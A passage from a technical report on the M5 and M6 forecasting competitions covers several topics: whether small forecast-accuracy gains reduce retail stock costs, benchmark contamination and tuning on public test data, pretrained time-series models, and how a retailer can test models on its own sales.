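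Across all levels, Lokad's team came sixth of 909 with a score of 0.162, while the winner scored 0.154. In a blog post, Lokad argues, without a cost calculation, that a 5% reduction in pinball loss would be "almost unnoticeable" in dollars, even for a chain like Walmart. Lokad had a reason to play down a 5% difference, since that is the gap between its team and the winner.

### Pack sizes

Kolassa's more specific reason for expecting small gains to disappear is that stores often have to order in packs. Suppose a product sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6. But if the product comes in packs of 8 and the shelf is empty, the store orders one pack either way. If 6 units are left, neither forecast leads to an order.

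Such packs are common. At a European retailer that Kolassa works with, stores could order only 168 of 929 products (18%) singly. Another 381 came only in packs of 12 and 159 only in packs of 6, and the largest pack held 100 units. Kolassa compared these pack sizes with quantile forecasts for the M5 products. Depending on the forecasting method, 73 to 90% of the 97.5% quantiles were at most 6 units, so one pack would often cover even a very busy day.

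A better forecast still affects orders when stock comes in packs. Suppose two forecasts lead to target stock levels 2 units apart and the pack size is 8. If the stock on hand varies evenly, the two orders will be the same three quarters of the time and differ by 8 units the rest of the time. The average difference is still 2 units, but it is concentrated in fewer orders. But a store that rounds its orders up has extra stock to protect it against forecasts that are too low. Only a simulation can show how much accuracy still matters after both effects.

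### Simulations of stock costs

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) is the most direct academic test. Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos also helped organise M5. The three researchers used popular methods to produce quantile forecasts for the M5 data and applied them in several versions of the order-up-to policy. They added up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales, and compared products with different demand patterns.

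Forecast accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for products that sold intermittently and when the store ordered often and received deliveries quickly. These conditions are common in supermarkets.

A more accurate forecast can lead to a more costly order when missing in one direction costs more than missing in the other. Suppose demand is 10 units and a store orders exactly the forecast amount. A forecast of 8 is more accurate than one of 13, but with the VN2 costs, ordering 8 loses two sales and costs 2.0, while ordering 13 leaves three units over and costs 0.6.

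*Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example with real sales. It uses seven methods to forecast sales in one California food department a day ahead, and sets each day's order equal to the forecast. A leftover unit cost 1, and a lost sale cost 2, 5 or 10. The last column shows how far the average order was above average demand for six of the methods, calculated from the costs the paper reports at different prices for a lost sale.

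| Method | Root mean squared error | Daily cost, lost sale = 2 | Daily cost, lost sale = 5 | Average order minus average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 0.01 |
| Temporal CNN (neural network) | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 0.01 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 0.10 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 0.13 |
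| Naive | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 0.00 |

More accurate methods usually lead to lower stock costs. When a lost sale costs 5, the rankings of the seven methods by accuracy and by cost have a correlation of 0.93. The rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of methods with similar accuracy, and in each pair the method with larger stock orders has the lower cost. The temporal CNN's forecasts were about 6% too high on average, which made them less accurate but reduced lost sales.

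A store could get the same benefit from the more accurate LSTM by ordering more than the mean it forecasts. No real store would order the way these simulated ones did, since even the best method met only 63% of demand. Much of the disagreement between accuracy and cost in this study therefore comes from the poor ordering rule.

Johann Robette of the French software firm Vekia simulated stock orders based on the top 50 M5 entries and the organisers' 24 benchmarks. Vekia published the results in a 2021 article, *The last will be first, and the first last*. Each simulated store ordered once a week, waited three days for deliveries, bought in realistic pack sizes and aimed to meet demand 95% of the time. Total costs ranged from $77,200 to $116,500, a spread equal to 1.4% of sales. Seventeen of the top 50 entries led to higher costs than ESX, the organisers' exponential smoothing benchmark with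 calendar features. The entry with the lowest costs came from Nodalpoints, 21st in the official ranking. Matthias Anderer's second-place entry had the highest costs of any forecast except the naive method.

Vekia has a commercial interest in this result, because the article promotes the company's own cost-based measure of forecast quality. The article's assumptions also seem to favour forecasts that are too high. They imply that, for a $1 food product, keeping an unsold unit another week costs less than a tenth of a cent, while a lost sale costs 28 cents. Under the newsvendor rule, which balances these two costs, the store should aim to meet demand more than 99% of the time. It aimed for only 95%, so it held too little stock, and a forecast that was too high would usually have saved money.

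This may explain why Nodalpoints did so well. Multiplying its forecasts by 0.97 would have improved its M5 score, so they were probably slightly too high. Anderer's whole-number forecasts may lead a store to order none of a slow product, because the forecast can be zero every day even if customers buy about three units a week. Vekia did not test either explanation. The costs are also based on only three weekly orders per product in the private test period, so luck affects this ranking as well as the official one.

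Robette repeated the exercise with more forecasts. *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?* (Robette, 2023) concludes that better accuracy does not guarantee added value and can even destroy value. *Forecasting Fallacy Exposed* (Robette, 2024) reports results based on about 130 published sets of M5 forecasts. A more accurate forecast left the order unchanged in 80% of cases, improved the financial result in 12.6% and worsened it in 7.3%. The gains were worth $8,376 and the losses $3,251, so more accurate forecasts paid off overall, even though more than a third of those that changed an order made the result worse.

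The most accurate forecasts don't always lead to the lowest costs outside retail either. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) simulated spare parts inventories using artificial demand data. XGBoost and random forests were the most accurate methods, but Croston's method and its variants could lead to substantially lower costs.

### Whether small gains in accuracy cut stock

Makridakis and colleagues write that even minor improvements in accuracy can substantially reduce stock and improve service, and cite three studies. Kolassa replies that none of the three applies to the daily restocking of supermarkets. One used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company. Another covered aircraft spare parts, which are usually much more expensive than groceries and don't come in multi-unit packs. The third, in his view, assumed values that are very unrealistic for retail.

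Kolassa's criticism of the evidence is convincing. The organisers acknowledge that they had no data on Walmart's holding costs, lost sales or ordering rules, and so could not express the winners' gains in dollars. But Kolassa's claim that better retail forecasts have surprisingly little effect on stock rests mainly on his experience. He did not simulate any orders, and he calls for studies that use real pack sizes and delivery schedules. Robette's results support his view that a better forecast rarely changes an order, but they also show a positive return on average.

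The winning entry beat ES_bu by 22% on the official score but by only 3.4% at level 12, the level that matters most for restocking. Even if the organisers are right about small gains, a retailer should apply their claim to the 3.4%. The larger gains on totals could still help with other decisions, such as how much to buy for a regional warehouse.

A retailer may therefore do better to improve a few forecasts substantially than to improve all of them slightly. Kolassa gives promotions as one case where accuracy clearly matters, because the quantities are often much larger than a pack. According to the journal Foresight, Robette and Alexandre Warembourg propose a "triage" to find the series where a better forecast is most likely to be worthwhile. Kolassa adds that challenging logistical constraints, such as pack sizes, may sometimes be more useful than pursuing more accuracy.

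### Why recorded sales understate demand

All of these results depend on sales records, which don't show what customers would have bought if the shelf had not been empty. In the ten-day example, a store with 10 units available sells only 8.75 on average when customers want 10. If it treats these sales as demand and stocks 9 units next time, it will sell 8.2 on average. If it then stocks 8, it will sell 7.5. Each forecast looks reasonably accurate, but the store loses more and more customers. With 15 units available, it would sell 9.9, and its sales records would nearly match demand.

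The M5 data did not include stock levels, so teams could not tell whether a product had no sales because nobody wanted it or because it was out of stock. De Rezende and colleagues write that they could not model stock-outs properly with the available data. Lokad calls M5 a contest in forecasting sales rather than demand, and reports that its team's biggest technical difficulty was having to forecast stock-outs as well. Correctly predicting zero sales for an empty shelf improved a model's M5 score, but a store that used that forecast to decide its orders would order nothing and the shelf would stay empty.

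The stock simulations have the same weakness. Marik and colleagues and Vekia both treated recorded sales as demand, so they missed the sales that Walmart had already lost and probably made high forecasts look more wasteful than they would have been.

The VN2 contest dealt with part of this problem by giving participants records of past stock-outs along with weekly sales. They placed weekly orders for six weeks, with a two-week wait for each delivery, and the lowest total cost won. This scoring rewards good orders directly, but six rounds is a short test.

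## Testing newer models once the answers are public

Researchers still use M5 to test new forecasting models, but a good score is easier to get now than it was in June 2020, when the private test period was still hidden. Anyone can now download the sales for those 28 days and score as many forecasts as they like. The winners' code is public too. A researcher who builds on YeonJun Im's design is using choices that won on these same four weeks, and so benefits from some of Im's luck even without looking at the test sales.

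### Tuning on the answers and training on them

A researcher who tries many settings and keeps those that score best on the test period is tuning on the answers. This leads to adaptive overfitting, even though the model never trains on the test sales. For example, a single multiplier chosen afterwards would have lifted Nasios and Vogklis from 21st place to first. If a new model beats Im by a few per cent on the private test period, its whole lead may therefore come from one well-chosen constant.

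A pretrained model learns from a large collection of series before anyone applies it to a particular task. If that collection contains the complete M5 data, the model has already trained on the numbers it will later be tested on. It may have learned, for instance, how much Walmart sold in June 2016. Researchers can avoid tuning on the answers by using only earlier weeks to choose settings, but they can't remove M5 from a finished model and may not know that the training data included it.

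Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned their models without the answers and measured how much of the improvement lasted. They compared LightGBM with what they call a world model, a neural network that carries a running description of each product forward in time under the planned prices and promotions. Their 1,029 trial runs covered nine datasets. On each dataset they chose settings by the scores on some early periods, and also scored one later period that played no part in the choice. These are the M5 results:

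| Model | Periods used for tuning: before and after | Period left out: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.603, 0.556 | 0.553, 0.522 |
| World model | 0.570, 0.533 | 0.550, 0.534 |

About two thirds of LightGBM's gain and a little under half of the world model's carried over to the period left out. Tuning was less dependable on other datasets. It improved LightGBM on the tuning periods of all nine datasets but made it worse on the period left out in five of them, which a paper reporting only the tuning periods would not have shown. Across all the settings that Iyer and Dabbeeru tested fully, the change on the tuning periods correlated with the change on the period left out at 0.29 for the world model and 0.05 for LightGBM. These low correlations partly reflect chance, because a single period is a noisy check.

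### Scores from different weeks

A new score is comparable with those in the 2020 table only if it covers the same weeks and series, uses the same error measure and was produced under the same rules. Papers often differ from the competition on at least one of these points.

Iyer and Dabbeeru, for example, report a score of 0.551 for LightGBM on what they call the competition's evaluation period, but their data end on 22 May 2016, so they scored the public test period. The same score on the actual evaluation period would have made the top 20 in 2020. On the public test period, Im's winning code scored 0.634 when Ma and Fildes re-ran it, so Iyer and Dabbeeru's LightGBM was 13% better, though other methods had done better still.

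They also scored the 12 weeks from 29 February to 22 May, split into three of the five periods that Ma and Fildes used. This allows a fairer comparison between 2026 models and methods built on the 2020 contest.

| Method | Average score over the three periods |
|---|---|
| Middle-out model (Ma and Fildes) | 0.572 |
| Average of LightGBM and the world model (2026) | 0.587 |
| Im's winning entry, re-run | 0.595 |
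| World model (2026) | 0.595 |
| LightGBM (2026) | 0.618 |

The best of the 2026 forecasts beat Im's entry by a little over 1%, and the middle-out model beat them all. Im had used these weeks to check the winning entry, and Ma and Fildes built the middle-out model after the sales were public, so both models had an advantage. Iyer and Dabbeeru kept these weeks out of their tuning. Even so, the comparison gives no sign of large progress over the six years.

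The choice of series matters as well. Petropoulos and colleagues reported errors of about 0.71 for single products, 20% lower than Im's 0.884, but they left out products with short histories, weighted the rest equally and used different weeks.

### Scores from different measures

Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, tested their company's forecasting software on M5, using five methods with default or fixed settings and no tuning. The table includes the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error, on past data, of repeating the previous week's sales. The MASE column weights each product-store series equally and averages over three periods, while the other two columns of figures cover only the last period.

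| Method | MASE | M5 score (WRMSSE) | Total forecast as a share of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS (neural network) | 0.874 | 1.888 | 70% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.050 | 0.673 | 99% |
| Croston's method | 1.073 | 0.957 | 103% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 0.847 | 99% |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.045 | 106% |

NHITS is the best method by MASE and by far the worst by the M5 score. It was trained to minimise absolute error, so it tended to forecast too little for slow-selling products. Its forecasts score well on individual products, but their total is 30% below actual sales. If a paper reported only MASE, NHITS would appear to be the best choice, but a retailer using it would be badly understocked.

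The paper doesn't give dates for the last period, but we can infer them from the scores. Its scores for the seasonal naive method (0.847) and Croston's method (0.957) match those the M5 organisers got on the private test period, which is very unlikely unless the weeks and the formula are the same. Any researcher can run this check before publishing a new score. If the seasonal naive method doesn't score 0.847, something differs from the 2020 contest.

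LightGBM's score of 1.045 is twice Im's 0.520, although Im also used LightGBM. Sprangers and colleagues gave the program only three lagged sales values, the weekday and the month, and they warn against reading their table as a ranking of methods. A new model that "beats LightGBM on M5" might therefore still be less accurate than repeating last week's sales. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how the researchers set up and tuned LightGBM.

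The unit of time can also change the result. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared LightGBM with the world model on four periods from November 2015 to February 2016. LightGBM was slightly ahead when they scored each day, with an error of 0.697 against 0.709. When they scored the total for each four-week period, the world model had an error of 0.598 and LightGBM 0.953. LightGBM's daily errors tended to be in the same direction, so they added up instead of cancelling. A retailer that buys stock for a four-week promotion would care more about the error in the four-week totals.

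### Pretrained models and M5

Pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, can take the past values of a series they have never seen and forecast it without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. Well-known examples are Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, which do well on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks from many fields. *AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that, measured by MASE, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 had errors about 30% lower on average than the seasonal naive method, and Moirai 2 had errors 27% lower.

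M5 is a less suitable test for foundation models. Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services write that many recent foundation models had M5 in their pretraining data, so the team did not compare its own model with any of them on M5. They don't name the models. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai have each appeared in several versions, and the training data can change between versions. Interpreting an M5 score for one of them therefore requires checking the training data of that exact version.

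Excluding M5 from a model's training data may not be enough. If the data include another retailer's sales from May and June 2016, the model may have learned something about the holidays, weather or economy of those weeks. No one making a real forecast in May 2016 could have used that information, because it did not exist yet.

Wang and colleagues kept M5 out of the pretraining data for their model, AME-TS, which learned from about 3.5 million series with 18 billion observations. The model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each part of a series to a few of them. During training, measures of a series' trend, seasonality, regularity and share of repeated values guide this choice. They tested AME-TS on M5 without further training (zero-shot) and again after further training on the M5 training data (fine-tuning).

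| Level | ES_bu (2020) | Im (2020) | AME-TS, zero-shot | AME-TS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of levels 1 to 9 | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0.531 | 0.419 |
| 10 Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| 11 Product in each state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.860 | 0.781 |
| 12 Product in each store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.765 |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.613 | 0.506 |

Taken at face value, these results are striking. Without any training on Walmart's sales, AME-TS beat exponential smoothing (ES_bu) by almost 9%. After fine-tuning, it beat Im by 2.7% without using any information about prices or events. The whole gain over Im came from single products, and Im was still better on totals.

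There are good reasons to doubt that the scores are comparable. The top 50 teams of 2020 all scored between 0.875 and 0.912 at level 12, so 0.765 would be a very large improvement. Wang and colleagues do not state which 28 days they scored, but an easier period alone would not explain the result, since the lowest level 12 score in Ma and Fildes's five periods was 0.814. AME-TS was also trained on absolute error, which normally leads to poor squared errors on products with many days without sales. Its error is smaller at level 10 than at level 12, whereas the error is larger at level 10 for ES_bu and every 2020 entry whose scores appear in this report's tables. A different way of calculating the scale or the weights could produce this pattern.

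AME-TS may also have been tested under looser rules. During fine-tuning it trained equally often on series from each of the 12 levels, and the paper does not describe adding up product forecasts to get the totals, which teams in 2020 had to do. If AME-TS could forecast each level separately, the fairer comparison would be with the best 2020 score at each level. Those scores average 0.508, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.506, although picking the best team for each level takes hindsight.

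The zero-shot result is easier to believe than the fine-tuned one in one respect, because someone fine-tuning a model could use the test score to make choices. Wang and colleagues report 20,000 training steps in the main text and 6,000 to 10,000 in the appendix, and they don't explain in either place how they chose the final model. Other researchers could settle these questions by running the code on stated dates.

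Iyer and Dabbeeru used TimesFM's mean forecasts on M5 because its median forecasts added up to far less than actual sales. A retailer trying a pretrained model should check whether the forecasts it gets are means or medians.

The safest test of a pretrained model uses sales made after its release. If a model beats a retailer's tuned LightGBM by 10% on old public data but by only 2% on sales since its release, leakage is one possible reason for the difference, and the 2% is the better guide to what the retailer will gain.

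### Principles for better contests

In *The future of forecasting competitions*, Makridakis and colleagues proposed seven principles for later contests. Several respond directly to weaknesses of M5.

| Principle | Proposal | What M5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Entrants submit code, or at least a program that others can run | Required code only from prize winners |
| Representativeness | Use varied data, including times when past patterns break down | Used ten stores of one retailer |
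| Robust evaluation | Score several periods, if possible over a full year or more | Scored one period of 28 days |
| Effect on decisions | Measure the value of the forecasts, in money where possible | Measured forecast error only |
| Added value | Compare entries with earlier winners and count computing costs | Used 24 benchmarks and did not score costs |
| Knowledge | Find out why a method works and where else it would work | Obtained descriptions of 17 of the top 50 methods |
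| Joint approach | Combine academic publication with Kaggle's open collaboration | Did this in part |

Forecasting contests had paid the least attention to decisions. None of the 17 that Makridakis and colleagues reviewed asked entrants to make decisions or scored entries by their costs or benefits. The later VN2 contest did both for retail.

When a contest scores several periods, entrants tire of sending new forecasts and drop out. Makridakis and colleagues suggest contests in which entrants submit only code. The organisers would run it on as many periods as they like, perhaps every week, and let entrants revise it once a quarter. They could also set a time limit on a standard computer to rule out methods too slow for daily use. If entrants submit their code before the sales take place, nobody can tune on the answers. A pretrained model could still have been trained on old data, but not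 on the new sales.

Another proposal is a forecasting "athlon", a group of contests on different kinds of data, with a winner for each contest and an overall winner. A method that happened to suit one retailer's spring sales would be unlikely to win overall.

### M6: twelve rounds of live forecasts

The next M competition tested some of these ideas on financial markets. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe how teams made forecasts for 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares). There were 12 deadlines, four weeks apart, from 6 March 2022 to 8 January 2023. Teams had to submit each forecast before the four weeks it covered, so there were no answers to leak. A leaderboard showed updated results every day, and the prizes totalled $300,000.

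Teams had two tasks. They forecast how each asset's return would rank among the 100, giving a probability for each fifth of the ranking. They also decided how much to invest in each asset, including bets that its price would fall. The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score:

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(Q_j-F_j\right)^2$$

Here *F* is the forecast probability that the asset ends up in one of the lowest *j* fifths, and *Q* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, so it scored 0.24 for an asset that ended in the top or bottom fifth and 0.08 for one in the middle, with an average of 0.16 over all assets. For investments, the score was the return divided by its day-to-day variation, and the benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets.

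Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23%) made better forecasts than the benchmark over the whole contest and 47 (29%) made better investments. Only 11 did both, and none of these 11 improved on the benchmark's forecasts by more than 2.2%.

The monthly results help show whether the successful teams stayed ahead. Three teams beat the benchmark's forecasts in all 12 rounds. If every team had an even chance in each round and the rounds were independent, the expected number of such teams would be 163/4,096, or about 0.04. So a few teams probably had a small but lasting forecasting advantage. In investment, no team beat the benchmark in all 12 rounds, and one did so in 11. By the same calculation, luck alone would produce about 0.5 teams with 11 or more successes, so this result is consistent with luck.

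Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the investment results were compatible with every team having the same expected return for the risk it took. In simulated contests with 163 equally skilled teams, a standard test wrongly found differences in skill every time, because one year is too short for so many teams. Staněk therefore built a comparison by randomly reversing each team's investments in each round, so that no team had any skill on average. In simulations, the corrected test produced false alarms at about the intended rate.

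The test gave a p-value of 0.926 for the real contest, so the differences between teams were no larger than luck would produce. Randomly chosen portfolios also produced top results as extreme as the real ones. The teams may still have differed in skill, since one year of returns may be too little to reveal a modest advantage, but even 12 live rounds were not enough to identify a skilled investor. Makridakis and colleagues likewise say that separating skill from luck would take a much longer test, though they still conclude that a small group of teams clearly outperformed the rest.

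Staněk also found that a team with no ability to predict returns could improve its chance of winning by adjusting its investments to its rank. A team that is behind should hold different investments from the leader, because copying the leader cannot close the gap. The live leaderboard, which gave teams useful feedback, also made this strategy possible.

In the M6 competition, teams with better forecasts did not generally make better investments. Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark, the correlation between the forecasting and investment scores was only 0.04. Some teams may not have used their own forecasts when investing. The result suggests that a retailer who cares mainly about decisions should use a contest that scores them directly.

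Keeping teams active was difficult, as the organisers had expected. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted a new entry in every round, and 39 never updated their first. The organisers carried old entries forward, and by the last round 42.5% of all entries were more than six months old. All five winners of the forecasting prizes had updated in every round, but across all teams the number of updates had little connection with performance.

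The M6 findings about luck don't apply directly to retail. Investors trade on predictable patterns in share prices until those patterns disappear, but retail patterns such as higher weekend sales persist. A retail contest with 12 live rounds could therefore reveal differences in skill that M6 could not, though like M6 it would have trouble keeping teams involved.

### Testing a model on a retailer's own sales

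Unlike researchers who use M5, a retailer can test models on its own recent sales, which are not public, so its test can be cleaner than most published ones. Iyer and Dabbeeru advise anyone who adopts their findings to test all the methods again on their own data, including the ones that lost.

Before running any tests, the retailer should write down the decision that the forecast will support, the measure of success, the test periods and the improvement that would justify a change. Doing so makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. Iyer and Dabbeeru wrote such a plan for their own study and dated every later change to it.

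The benchmark also needs to stay fixed. Exponential smoothing with a weekly pattern is a good choice, alongside the retailer's current forecast. If the new model is compared with LightGBM, both should get the same amount of tuning and the same price and promotion data.

With three years of daily sales, the retailer could divide the 156 weeks as follows. Each test trains on all the weeks before it.

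| Weeks | Use | Four-week test periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 84 | Training only | None |
| 85 to 100 | Choosing settings | 4 |
| 101 to 152 | Comparing the tuned models with the benchmark | 13 |
| 153 to 156 | Final test | 1 |

When choosing settings, the retailer has to allow for randomness in training. On Dominick's data, single versions of the world model that differed only in their random starting point had scores with a standard deviation of 6.3%, so a 3% gain from a single run would be weak evidence that a setting is better. Averaging the forecasts of five versions reduced the standard deviation to 1.8%. Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a new setting only if its average over three such runs beat the best so far by at least the normal spread between runs.

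The 13 comparison periods cover a full year, including the main holidays. Suppose the new model beats the benchmark by 3% on average, and its lead varies across periods with a standard deviation of 5%. The standard error is then 5/√13, or 1.4%, so the average lead is about twice its standard error. This is moderately good evidence, though a little weaker than it looks, because neighbouring periods share most of their training data.

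The retailer should choose a score that fits the decision it will use the forecasts to make. For store orders, it can use its real pack sizes and delivery times to simulate the orders it would have placed using each forecast, then add up the costs of leftover stock and lost sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran a simpler version in which a missing unit cost 1, 4 or 19 times as much as a leftover one. For a regional budget, the error on total dollar sales would be more suitable. In either case, the retailer should compare total forecast sales with total actual sales, a quick check that would have revealed the problem with the NHITS forecasts.

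The retailer should score the final four weeks only once, after choosing a model. In the example, a lead anywhere from −7% to 13% would be unsurprising, so this test can't confirm a 3% advantage, but it can reveal a serious failure. If a model led by 20% in every earlier period but had no lead in the final four weeks, the retailer should suspect that it tuned the model too closely to the earlier periods, or that sales have changed. If the retailer then adjusts the model and tests it again on the same four weeks, those weeks are no longer an independent test, and it needs to wait for new ones.

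Past data can still hide mistakes that only a live trial will expose. A historical price file may contain corrections that staff made later, or a weather column may hold the actual weather instead of the forecast. A model tested on such data has information it won't have in use. The retailer can check for this by running the new model alongside the old one for a few months and saving both forecasts before the sales take place, without changing any orders. This also gives a pretrained model a fair test, since the sales did not exist when it was trained.

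If the new model still does better, the retailer can use it to set orders in a randomly chosen half of its stores and compare their stock, waste and empty shelves with those in the other half. Forecast error alone is a poor guide here because orders affect sales. If a low forecast leads a store to order too little, the shelf can run empty and limit sales, which makes the forecast look accurate.
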